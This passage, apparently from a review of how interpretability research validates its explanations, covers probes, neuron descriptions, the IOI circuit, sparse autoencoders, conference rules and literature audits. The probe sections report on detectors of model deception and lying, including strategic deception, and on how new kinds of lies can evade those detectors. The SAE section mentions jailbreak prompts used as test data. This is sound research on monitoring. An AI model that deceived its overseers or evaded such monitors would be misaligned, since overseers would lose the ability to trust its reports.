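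The researchers divided the data into folds and scored each fold with a probe trained on the others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Truth and deception probes on other datasets

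A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The early probes that failed on statements containing "not" may have learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made tests on other datasets central to their analysis. They wrote several sets of simple statements, each set using one template and covering one topic, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained each probe on a random 80% of one set, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on all of every other set.

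In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the two larger models studied, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes also generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than".

Marks and Tegmark considered the rival explanation that the probes detect probable text. They trained further probes on text without factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was −0.89 on the negated statements, because the model assigns a higher probability to "Paris is not in France" than to most true sentences of that form. The probes for probable text did worse than chance where truth and probability were opposed. The negated statements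 were useful as shifted data because the two explanations predict different results on them.

They then tested whether adding each probe's direction to the model's activations would make it treat false statements as true. They again used shifted inputs, applying directions learned from other datasets to the Spanish statements. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction fitted to the city statements by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, scored 0.13, while the difference between the average activations on true and false city statements scored 0.77. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, so accuracy on new data did not show which direction would change the model's behaviour more.

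The interventions, unlike the classification tests, did not clearly separate truth from probability. A difference-in-means direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, nearly as high as the one learned from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are highly correlated on the Spanish statements. Repeating the interventions on negated statements could have separated the two, as negated statements did for classification.

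Later studies differed on how far truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several question-answering datasets and found that most did not transfer to the others. By contrast, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that probes generalized to strategic deception, in which a model deceives to reach a goal.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. They used five-fold cross-validation for the held-out test, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times over. For the shifted tests, they applied each probe to the other types of statement, to scenarios from earlier work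 such as insider trading, and to two new kinds of lying. In the first, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on held-out data and transferred well among the five types, but they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on the two new kinds of lying. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on the ordinary ones. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe separated true from false statements with the sign reversed, as one would expect if true statements counted as lies in its training data.

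A probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on all of them. This supports the claim of Ying and colleagues that a general truth direction exists even where a probe trained on one kind of data misses it. It does not show that the new probe would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie, because once a dataset is added to the training data, a test on it is held-out rather than shifted. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

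They could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the target data (R² = 0.98). That helps explain past failures, but a developer would need labelled examples of a new kind of lie to make the comparison.

Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the training method by how well probes transferred among the five types, so the transfer scores among those types include some selection error. They did not use data from the two new kinds of lying to make that choice, so the scores on those data are free of this error.

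An out-of-distribution test set can also differ too little from the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on lies about geography, science or history and tested it on the other two subjects. Every transfer score was a perfect 1.0. But all three datasets used the same template to elicit lies, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Changing the subject could not rule this out. A stricter evaluation would train the probe on one format of deception and test it on another.

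*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied the style of its test data as well as the domain, using eight changes of style. Its probes, in Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but lower when the data changed.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) used 29 datasets and left out each in turn, training probes on the other 28. The best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data but averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets that contained both classes. The paper also pooled the scores from these datasets and computed a single AUROC. Small neural network probes averaged 0.844 on the individual datasets but reached only 0.747 on the pooled scores.

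For example, suppose a probe gives positive examples a score of 0.4 and negative ones 0.2 on one dataset, but 0.9 and 0.6 on another of the same size. Within each dataset, it ranks every positive above every negative. When the datasets are pooled, the positives at 0.4 rank below the negatives at 0.6, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. A monitor that used this probe with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would miss every positive in the first dataset and raise a false alarm on every negative in the second. Averaging the AUROCs from separate datasets does not reveal this problem, because each AUROC measures only the ranking within one dataset.

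### Descriptions of neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the practice of reading a neuron's strongest examples and describing what they share. They used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 and to test the descriptions:

1. They ran the smaller model on text excerpts and recorded the neuron's activation at each token.
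2. They gave GPT-4 some of these excerpts, with the activations, and asked for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. They gave a language model the description and other excerpts without activations, and asked it to estimate the activation at each token.
4. They compared the estimates with the neuron's real activations. The score is high if the two rise and fall together.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as active on names that have already appeared. In the third step, the simulating model should predict high activations at the second "John" in an IOI prompt and low ones elsewhere. If the neuron is active on every name, the prediction will be wrong at the first "John" and at "Mary", and the score will fall.

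The third step makes this a held-out test, although nobody trained a classifier on the neuron's activations. A verbal description has no parameters to fit, but it can still overfit by describing a pattern that holds only in the excerpts used to write it. The procedure also turns an informal description into numerical predictions that other researchers can check.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of neuron descriptions scored poorly, and that the technique worked worse on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a description and then revised it based on the neuron's activations on them. A researcher who revises descriptions this way is using the counterexamples as discovery data and needs other text for the final score.

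Even a good score is limited evidence for a description, because the new excerpts come from the same source as the old ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly. It checked whether each neuron was active on all text that refers to the concept named in its description, and on no other text. It also intervened on the neurons to check whether they carried the concept to the model's output. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

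### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used prompts from the same 15 templates to find the IOI circuit and to score it, so they were unlikely to notice if the circuit worked only on those templates.

Their tests were demanding in another respect. Besides faithfulness, they introduced completeness and minimality. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C runs, and F(M) that of the full model. Completeness requires the two to stay close when the researcher removes the same set of heads K from both, so that for every K within the circuit

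|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and a researcher finds only one. The circuit is faithful, since either mechanism suffices. But if the researcher removes that mechanism from both, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, and the difference is large.

The circuit has too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers, gave small differences. The third method, a search that added heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score of 3.56. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed this test, the hardest of the three.

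Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect as small as 1% of the original logit difference. They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. This circuit was, if anything, more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

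In the greedy search, they looked for the set of heads that gave the worst result, averaging each set's results over prompts from familiar templates. They did not search for the prompts on which the circuit would do worst.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested some individual heads on data outside its templates. To check that Duplicate Token Heads respond to repetition in general, the researchers ran the model on random sequences of tokens and found that these heads attended to earlier occurrences of the same token. They used repeated random sequences to test the heads thought to continue a pattern. These tests support a general account of what some heads attend to, but not the claim that the whole circuit works outside the templates.

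Wang and colleagues came closest to testing their whole explanation on shifted data when they used a set of adversarial prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. In one example, they added a sentence in the middle of the prompt about Mary, the correct answer, having a good day. The model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals. In control prompts, the extra sentence mentioned John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

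This was a prediction about new data, and it could have failed. But it was not very specific, since the model still chose the right name more than three times out of four, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. They also ran only the full model on these prompts and left testing the circuit to future work. Nainani and colleagues ran that test in 2024 and found that the isolated circuit did better than the full model.

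### Automated tests and searches for circuits

In 2022, Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues studied the IOI circuit, also published causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations. The researcher states what information each component is supposed to carry, then replaces the component's activations with those from other inputs that share that information but otherwise differ. If the IOI account is right that a head signals only the position of the repeated name, its activations on a prompt about John and Mary should be interchangeable with those on a prompt about two other people, as long as the repeated name is in the same place. A large drop in performance after the replacement counts against the explanation.

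Causal scrubbing makes a hypothesis precise enough to test, but the researcher still chooses the inputs. They can run it on the prompts they used to develop the hypothesis, on held-out prompts, or on prompts from a different distribution, and a good result applies only to the kind of prompt they tested.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, a method that automates part of the search for circuits. It goes through the network's connections and removes those whose ablation barely changes the output. An important test was whether ACDC recovered circuits that other researchers had found by hand. This is a sensible way to judge a search method, but any limitation of the published circuit carries over into the test. For example, a search that perfectly reproduced the original IOI circuit would leave out the connections that Nainani and colleagues had to add for prompts in which both names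 repeat.

Circuit researchers have since moved towards using separate sets of prompts to find circuits and to evaluate them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, provides a split for each. Rai and colleagues describe what has become the common workflow, in which researchers rank the connections on one set of prompts, then keep the smallest number of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on a held-out test set.

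In this workflow, the researcher also uses the held-out set to choose the circuit's size. If any size reaches 80% faithfulness on that set, the chosen circuit is guaranteed to reach it, so the score is no longer independent evidence. The bias is probably small because the researcher selects only one number, but an unbiased score needs a third set. Rai and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their own comparisons by fixing the circuit's size at 5% of the model's connections.

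Sheng and Fu used a program to generate new formal proofs and reported each network's accuracy on two independently drawn sets of 100 examples per task, in case a single draw was lucky or unlucky. For a network that is right 90% of the time, the standard error on 100 examples is 3 percentage points, so a second set is a useful check. They used these sets to measure how well the networks solved the tasks, which doesn't show how well an extracted circuit carries over to new proofs.

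### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, because there are no known correct features to compare an SAE's features against. They asked whether SAE features help detect harmful requests in kinds of prompts that the detector was not trained on. They thought a probe built from a few meaningful features might ignore accidental patterns that an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, would pick up.

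They built the shifted data by changing both the source of the requests and the ways of disguising them.

| | Training and validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, prompts that only seem harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusal) | Four, including a role play and a machine-generated suffix | Two others |
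| Harmless tasks applied to harmful text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The harmless tasks make the test harder because the prompt still contains a harmful request but does not ask the model to fulfil it. When Smith and colleagues had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training data, which also made the shift to the test data harder.

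They ran the probes on Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20. Ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly, even on the shifted data. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

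A held-out test alone would have made the 20-feature probes look successful, but on shifted data they did worse than probes trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse on shifted data too, so the SAE had apparently discarded information that the task required.

The comparison slightly favoured the linear probes. While preparing the data, the team used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences. Without that cleaning, the linear probes might have learned the formatting and generalized worse. Another possible explanation for the result is that the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept for an SAE to find.

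Smith and colleagues decided to give less priority to basic research on SAEs. They wrote that their own result was not enough to justify the change, but that several other groups had also reported negative results. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as finding spurious correlations. Neither group dismissed SAEs altogether, and Smith's team at DeepMind kept them for exploring unexplained failures.

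New data help less in showing whether SAE features are the ones a network really uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* addressed this question using synthetic activations built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Measuring reconstruction again on held-out activations would not have revealed the missing features.

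### Comparing the families

The table covers a chosen sample of studies and is not an estimate of how common each kind of test is. Shifted tests are almost certainly overrepresented because several of the probing studies were designed to investigate generalization.

| Study | Discovery data | Test data | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probes** | | | |
| Hewitt and Liang | Penn Treebank training sentences | Its development sentences | Held-out |
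| Marks and Tegmark | 80% of one set of statements | The other 20%; other sets | Held-out and shifted |
| Ying and colleagues | Four fifths of one type of statement | The other fifth; other types and new kinds of lying | Held-out and shifted |
| *Rift* | Lies and honest answers on one subject | The same subject by cross-validation; two other subjects | Held-out and shifted, with a shared template |
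| *Latent Undertow* | 28 datasets | The 29th | Shifted |
| **Neuron descriptions** | | | |
| Bills and colleagues | Excerpts with activations | Other excerpts | Held-out |
| **Circuits** | | | |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts from 15 templates | The same templates; random tokens for some heads; adversarial prompts for the full model | Same source for the circuit; shifted for some heads and the model |
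| Rai and colleagues | 600 prompts of one variant | 200 new prompts of that variant; other variants | Held-out and shifted |
| **SAE features** | | | |
| Smith and colleagues | 4,046 labelled prompts | 1,014 of the same kind; 3,850 from other sources | Held-out and shifted |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Synthetic activations | The known features behind them | Known answer |

The sample partly supports the idea that methods that train a classifier inherited held-out testing, while methods that grew out of case analysis did not. Hewitt and Liang had a ready-made split in 2019, whereas Wang and colleagues used one set of templates throughout in 2022. The SAE results also fit, since the DeepMind team split its data in the usual way for classifier training when it built a classifier from SAE features.

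Neuron descriptions do not fit the distinction between classifiers and case analysis. Bills and colleagues trained no classifier on the neurons, yet they scored each description on excerpts that GPT-4 had not seen when writing it. Recent circuit studies also use separate prompts without training a classifier. Like probes, these methods produce an explanation automatically and have a numerical score that a computer can calculate on any new example. With both in place, holding out some examples takes little extra work. Wang and colleagues already had the score, but they found their circuit through a long series of separate experiments rather than an automatic procedure. This account fits the sample better than the original distinction does, but the sample is too small to establish it.

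Neither account explains why some studies used shifted data. Hewitt and Liang used the standard split, which included held-out sentences but no new kind of text, and they used a control task to address memorized words. Wang and colleagues had no held-out set, but they tested random tokens and adversarial prompts because they could derive predictions about both from their explanation.

Good practice with data also does not make a family's evidence stronger overall. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places probing classifiers in its lowest category, "Proposed", because they do not intervene on the network. It places the IOI circuit one category higher because of its causal evidence, even though that evidence comes from a narrower range of prompts.

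## What conferences, workshops and reviewers ask of authors

Authors can ignore research agendas and proposed guidelines and still publish. Conferences and workshops have more influence because they decide which papers to accept. A request for tests on new data can be a written requirement, which authors must meet to get a paper accepted. It can also be a habit of reviewers, which affects a paper only if its own reviewers share it. If the request is only advice, authors can ignore it and still publish, though someone else may later test their explanation and find it wrong.

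None of the conferences and workshops discussed here requires authors to test an explanation on held-out or shifted data. The only written rule of that kind applied to a competition at a 2025 workshop, not to the workshop's papers. This fits Lan and colleagues' broader complaint that mechanistic interpretability has grown without widely enforced standards for auditing experiments.

### The nearest wording

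NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are large general conferences on machine learning. NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, ICML (2024) gave authors a similar list of good practices, and ICLR publishes a guide for reviewers. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Reviewers follow the *ARR peer review guidelines*, and authors fill in the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*.

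Two workshops specialize in interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) first met at ICML and met again a year later at NeurIPS, when its organizers summarized their rules in an email, *Reminder* (2025). BlackboxNLP, which covers language models, set out its topics in its *Call for Papers* (2025).

| Document | Nearest wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, author checklist | Claims should match results in "how much the results can be expected to generalize" | A "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection |
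| ICML, author guidelines | Do the main claims "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope"? | Good practice |
| ICLR, 2026 reviewer guide | "Does the paper support the claims?" | One of four key questions for accepting or rejecting a paper |
| ACL Rolling Review, reviewer guidelines | Faults "a sample that does not represent the population about which the claim is made" | Reviewers should point it out, case by case |
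| ACL Rolling Review, author checklist | Hyperparameters "should not be tuned on the evaluation (held-out) dataset" | A "no" with a proper justification is acceptable |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 call | "How do we avoid spurious explanations" | Topic for discussion |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025 email | "Works that downplay or omit significant limitations will not be accepted" | Grounds for rejection |
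| BlackboxNLP, 2025 call | "how do we know the explanation is faithful to the model?" | Topic on which it invites papers |

Most of this wording concerns whether a claim matches its evidence. Suppose an author tests 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on 15 templates and claims that they perform indirect object identification (IOI). A reviewer for ACL Rolling Review could object that 15 templates do not represent all the sentences the claim covers. The author could respond by testing other sentences or by limiting the claim to the templates. Räuker and colleagues left authors the same two options in 2022.

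ACL Rolling Review also asks reviewers to check whether a paper presents hypotheses as conclusions, or reports the best results from an unknown number of trials. The second fault is a form of selection error, but an author could satisfy the reviewer without held-out data by disclosing the number of trials and correcting for it.

The NeurIPS wording on generalization appears in the original 2021 checklist and again in NeurIPS (2022) and NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* (2026). But NeurIPS enforces the checklist lightly, and it tells reviewers that authors should in general be rewarded for being open about limitations. ACL Rolling Review rejects a submission without review if its authors systematically fail to justify their answers or say where in the paper the information is, but it does not reject a paper just because the authors tested few datasets and said so.

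The 2025 workshop email has the strictest wording, because it makes an omission grounds for rejection. But an author who tested a circuit on only one set of templates could comply by saying so in the paper. The 2024 workshop judged submissions by originality, technical strength and relevance, and a reviewer could have counted a missing test on new data as a technical weakness. BlackboxNLP made the limitations section optional.

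### Held-out data in a checklist and a competition

Of the wording in the table, only the hyperparameter rule in ACL Rolling Review's checklist mentions held-out data. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses, such as how long to train a probe. ACL Rolling Review also asks authors for the sizes of their training, validation and test sets. Both items assume that a held-out set exists. An author who uses the same prompts to find a circuit and to score it has no split to report, and the checklist contains no instruction to create one.

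The rule could still be useful for circuits, where the number of connections to keep is a hyperparameter. In the common workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, researchers choose this number on the same held-out set they use for the final score. A reviewer could cite the checklist against this practice.

BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, went further and made held-out testing compulsory. In one track, entrants looked for circuits that perform specific tasks, such as IOI in GPT-2. They submitted either an importance score for each component or connection, or nine circuits with size limits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. In the other track, entrants trained a tool to find a known variable in a model's activations. Entrants could develop their methods on public validation and test sets, but the organizers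 scored every entry on a private test set.

The organizers scored each circuit separately on how well it performed the task and how closely it reproduced the full model's behaviour. The distinction matters on unfamiliar prompts. For example, on Nainani and colleagues' prompts with three Marys, the original IOI circuit would score well on the task but badly on matching the full model.

Entrants could submit twice a week, and the organizers published the results on a leaderboard. The call came out on 14 May and the deadline was 1 August, which allowed about 22 attempts. A team could therefore have gradually adapted its method to the private set, the same kind of overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for in ImageNet classifiers. The rules also did not require the private examples to differ in kind from the public ones, so a good score is evidence that a method works on held-out data but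 not necessarily on shifted data.

The competition shows that a workshop can require a held-out test when everyone works on the same tasks and submits results in the same format. Ordinary papers study different behaviours in different models, so the organizers could not have prepared a private test set for each one. They could have asked authors to hold out some prompts themselves, but did not do so in the call for papers.

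### What reviewers can ask for

Reviewers can ask for new data even if no rule requires it. ICLR lets them request limited additional experiments that "more thoroughly validate existing results". Scoring a circuit on fresh prompts fits this description, but searching for the circuit again in a larger model may not, and authors have little time for such a search. For the 2026 conference, they received reviews on 11 November and had until 3 December to discuss them.

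ACL Rolling Review is more wary of requests for extra experiments. It lists "The authors could also do [extra experiment X]" among the common problems with reviews, because a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claim. Reviewers who think the claim depends on a further experiment have to explain why. Otherwise, they should list the experiment under suggestions, not weaknesses. Authors can report reviewers who ignore this. Reviewers who see a revised version of the same paper should not normally raise new issues, so they should ask for any test on shifted prompts in the first round.

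These limits protect authors from endless demands. They also mean that a reviewer who wants new data has to show that the paper claims more than its data support.

The ICLR guide includes two reviews from earlier conferences as examples of good reviewing, and they show what reviewers ask for. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, so they are only indirect evidence about interpretability. The first reviewer leaned towards accepting a paper that had tested its method on a simulated pendulum, but wanted to see the effect of its improvements in several domains. This request concerns shifted data. The second reviewer leaned towards rejection and asked how the authors had tuned their parameters, which is a question about selection, and why they had done so few runs, which is a question about sampling error.

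Two reviews are too few to show how common such requests are, especially since ICLR chose them as model reviews. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, note that ICLR publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviews. So researchers could take a random sample of the interpretability papers and count how many reviewers asked for other prompts, datasets or models, and how many authors then added them.

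### Disagreement about what should generalize

In his 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan observed that even human reviewers may disagree on what it means for a study to generalize. His team ran into this problem while building MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research. He distinguished three questions a reviewer might have in mind, each of which would lead to a different experiment for an IOI paper.

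| What should generalize | Possible test for an IOI paper |
|---|---|
| The method, to other tasks | Use the same search to find a circuit for completing a span of years |
| The insight, to other models | Look for heads with the same functions in GPT-2 Medium |
| The conceptual takeaway, to similar contexts | Check whether the model also suppresses repeated names in ordinary stories |

An author could pass the first test with a circuit that works only on its own templates, because a search method can be useful even if each circuit it finds is narrow. An author could also pass the second test using only the original 15 templates. Only the third test requires new kinds of sentences. If a reviewer asks only whether the results generalize, the author may respond with an experiment on a larger model that leaves unclear whether the explanation depends on the prompts.

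This ambiguity also weakens the written rules. NeurIPS tells authors to match their claims to how far their results generalize, but an author and a reviewer can both follow that instruction while taking "generalize" to mean different things. A request for a score on 200 paraphrased prompts would be less ambiguous.

### Reviewers under pressure

Reviewers' habits help only if reviewers have the knowledge and attention to apply them. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Arditi and the other co-chairs ran every paper and review through Pangram, which detects AI-generated text. Pangram classified almost every 2024 review as human-written. In 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, including 17% that it flagged in full.

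For 24 papers that Pangram classified as heavily AI-generated, Arditi and colleagues compared a review it classified as AI-generated with one it classified as human-written. The AI-generated reviews scored the papers 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and the detector measures only writing style, so some of the flagged reviewers may have read the paper carefully and used AI to write up their notes. But if AI-generated reviews are more lenient in general, reviewers will less often ask demanding questions about the test data in weak papers.

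### Papers that report a failed test

Authors don't have to test their own explanations if other researchers can publish such tests. In 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed rigorous replications and critiques. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to treat a negative result as a weakness, because the field needs to know when something systematically fails where people could expect it to work.

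NeurIPS (2026) has a separate category for papers whose main contribution is a negative result. The result must be surprising and matter to the field, and the paper must go beyond reporting that an experiment did not turn out as hoped by analyzing the result in depth. A paper that reported only a lower faithfulness score for a published circuit on new prompts would probably not qualify. Nainani and colleagues did this kind of analysis when they traced the IOI circuit's unexpected success to the signal that ablation had erased. A simple check of whether a circuit still works on reworded prompts is useful to anyone who relies on that circuit, but may be better suited to a workshop.

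### Advice to newcomers

Advice from experienced researchers can be more specific than the conference rules. Lan and colleagues credit Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped organize the 2024 workshop, with well-written explanations of good experimental practice. They also credit ARENA, a public training curriculum, with teaching experimental methods systematically.

Some of the advice to newcomers is to switch regularly between exploring a model to form hypotheses and trying to break the ones they have. A newcomer who has labelled a neuron from the text that activates it most strongly should also look at text that activates it moderately, since the neuron may respond to something else there. To check a technique, they can study a circuit in depth in one model and then try the technique on another model from the same family.

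One suggested exercise has newcomers test an interpretation on shifted data. They look for neurons in a small model that seem to have a single meaning on Python code or on web text, then examine both sources together to see whether that meaning holds. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this on a larger scale with BERT, using four sources of text.

Researchers get such advice only if they look for it or work with someone who insists on it. Lan and colleagues think that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checks that the wider research community lacks. The workshop's growth may be widening this gap. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of its submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Some of these solo authors surely had mentors, but none had a co-author who could ask whether the explanation would hold on different prompts.

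## How common held-out validation is in published work

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many interpretability papers test their explanations on held-out or shifted data. Researchers auditing the literature have instead counted how often authors tried their explanations on people, claimed to check faithfulness, ran a test that could have refuted their claim, or released code that reproduces their results. These figures suggest that evaluation is often limited, but they don't measure testing on new data.

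Falsifiability, reproducibility and held-out validation can occur separately. Suppose a researcher claims that 26 heads in GPT-2 Small perform indirect object identification. The claim is falsifiable if some prompts could show it to be wrong, even if the researcher never looks for them. The result is reproducible if the researcher's code returns the same faithfulness score on the same prompts, so reproducing it requires no held-out prompts. If the researcher tests the circuit on held-out prompts and then loses the code, nobody can reproduce the test. Counts of papers with each property could therefore differ.

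### User studies

Explainable AI is the wider field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Reviews of its literature have often checked whether researchers tested their explanations on anyone. Early reviews covered few papers. One found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, and another found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning.

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language papers and preprints on explainable AI from the past decade. They found 18,254, excluding reviews and workshop papers. Searching the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" left 253 papers, and three people scored each one. Of these, 128 had tested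 their explanations on people (0.7% of the original 18,254), 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

Two other audits give much higher shares. Suh and colleagues cite the first, a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers.

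| Audit | Papers | How the auditors identified user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | Systematic review | About 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | A language model judged whether each paper claims one | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Phrases in the title or abstract, then reading | 0.7% |

The highest share is almost thirty times the lowest. The samples differ, since Scopus covers far more than the leading conferences, but the method of Suh and colleagues probably also missed many studies. They searched titles and abstracts for a list of phrases that did not include "user study". If a paper had no match, they did not read it and counted it as having no human evaluation. They reply that a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%.

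Abstracts can also suggest tests that the papers didn't run. Of the 237 relevant papers with a matching phrase, 46% had not tested their explanations on people. Some compared their output with labels that people had written earlier, and others used human data only for training. A count of held-out tests based on abstracts is likely to miss some tests and include others that were never run.

The 128 human evaluations also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and many only asked people whether an explanation seemed explainable. Participants in such a study might find the three-step account of IOI clear even though it doesn't cover prompts in which both names repeat. A user study tests an explanation on new data only if participants use it to predict the network's behavior on inputs that were not used to develop the explanation.

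### Claims to have tested faithfulness

Moshkovitz and colleagues took their 617 papers from six conferences held between 2023 and 2025, two each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to keep the papers that were mainly about explaining models. They then had Gemini answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, but did not ask it to judge whether the claims were sound.

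Across the six conferences, an average of 56% of the papers claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations, with a range of 49% to 63%. The corresponding figures were 62% for CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and 55% for ACL 2025.

None of the 20 questions was about held-out or shifted data, and the faithfulness figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how common validation on such data is. Researchers can test a circuit's faithfulness using only the prompts they used to find it. They can also report a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences without describing this as a test of faithfulness.

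To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question themselves, and agreed with the model on 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were spread over 20 questions, little more than one each, which is too few to tell how accurate the model was on faithfulness.

Errors of this size matter most for rare practices. Suppose the model answers each question wrongly 12% of the time. A practice that 58% of papers follow would then appear in 56%, one that 20% follow would appear in 27%, and one that none follow would appear in 12%. If held-out tests are rare, most of the papers that such an audit counts as using them could be misclassified.

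Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. 35% said they had evaluated its correctness with a quantitative metric. About 24% had assumed faithfulness or had not evaluated it, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. A score on held-out data is a quantitative metric, so held-out testing was probably uncommon in this group, although some respondents may have counted such a test as a "sanity check". Only 12% had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey is weak evidence about that field.

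### Tests that could refute a claim

Casper's audit is the smallest of these, covering four papers. To avoid picking his own examples, he took every NeurIPS 2021 paper with "interpretability" in its title. He judged that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find very compelling. Even if the four were a random sample of interpretability papers, finding none would be compatible, at the usual 5% level, with as many as 53% of all interpretability papers meeting that standard.

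Casper was also judging practical usefulness, so a paper with a thorough held-out test could still have failed.

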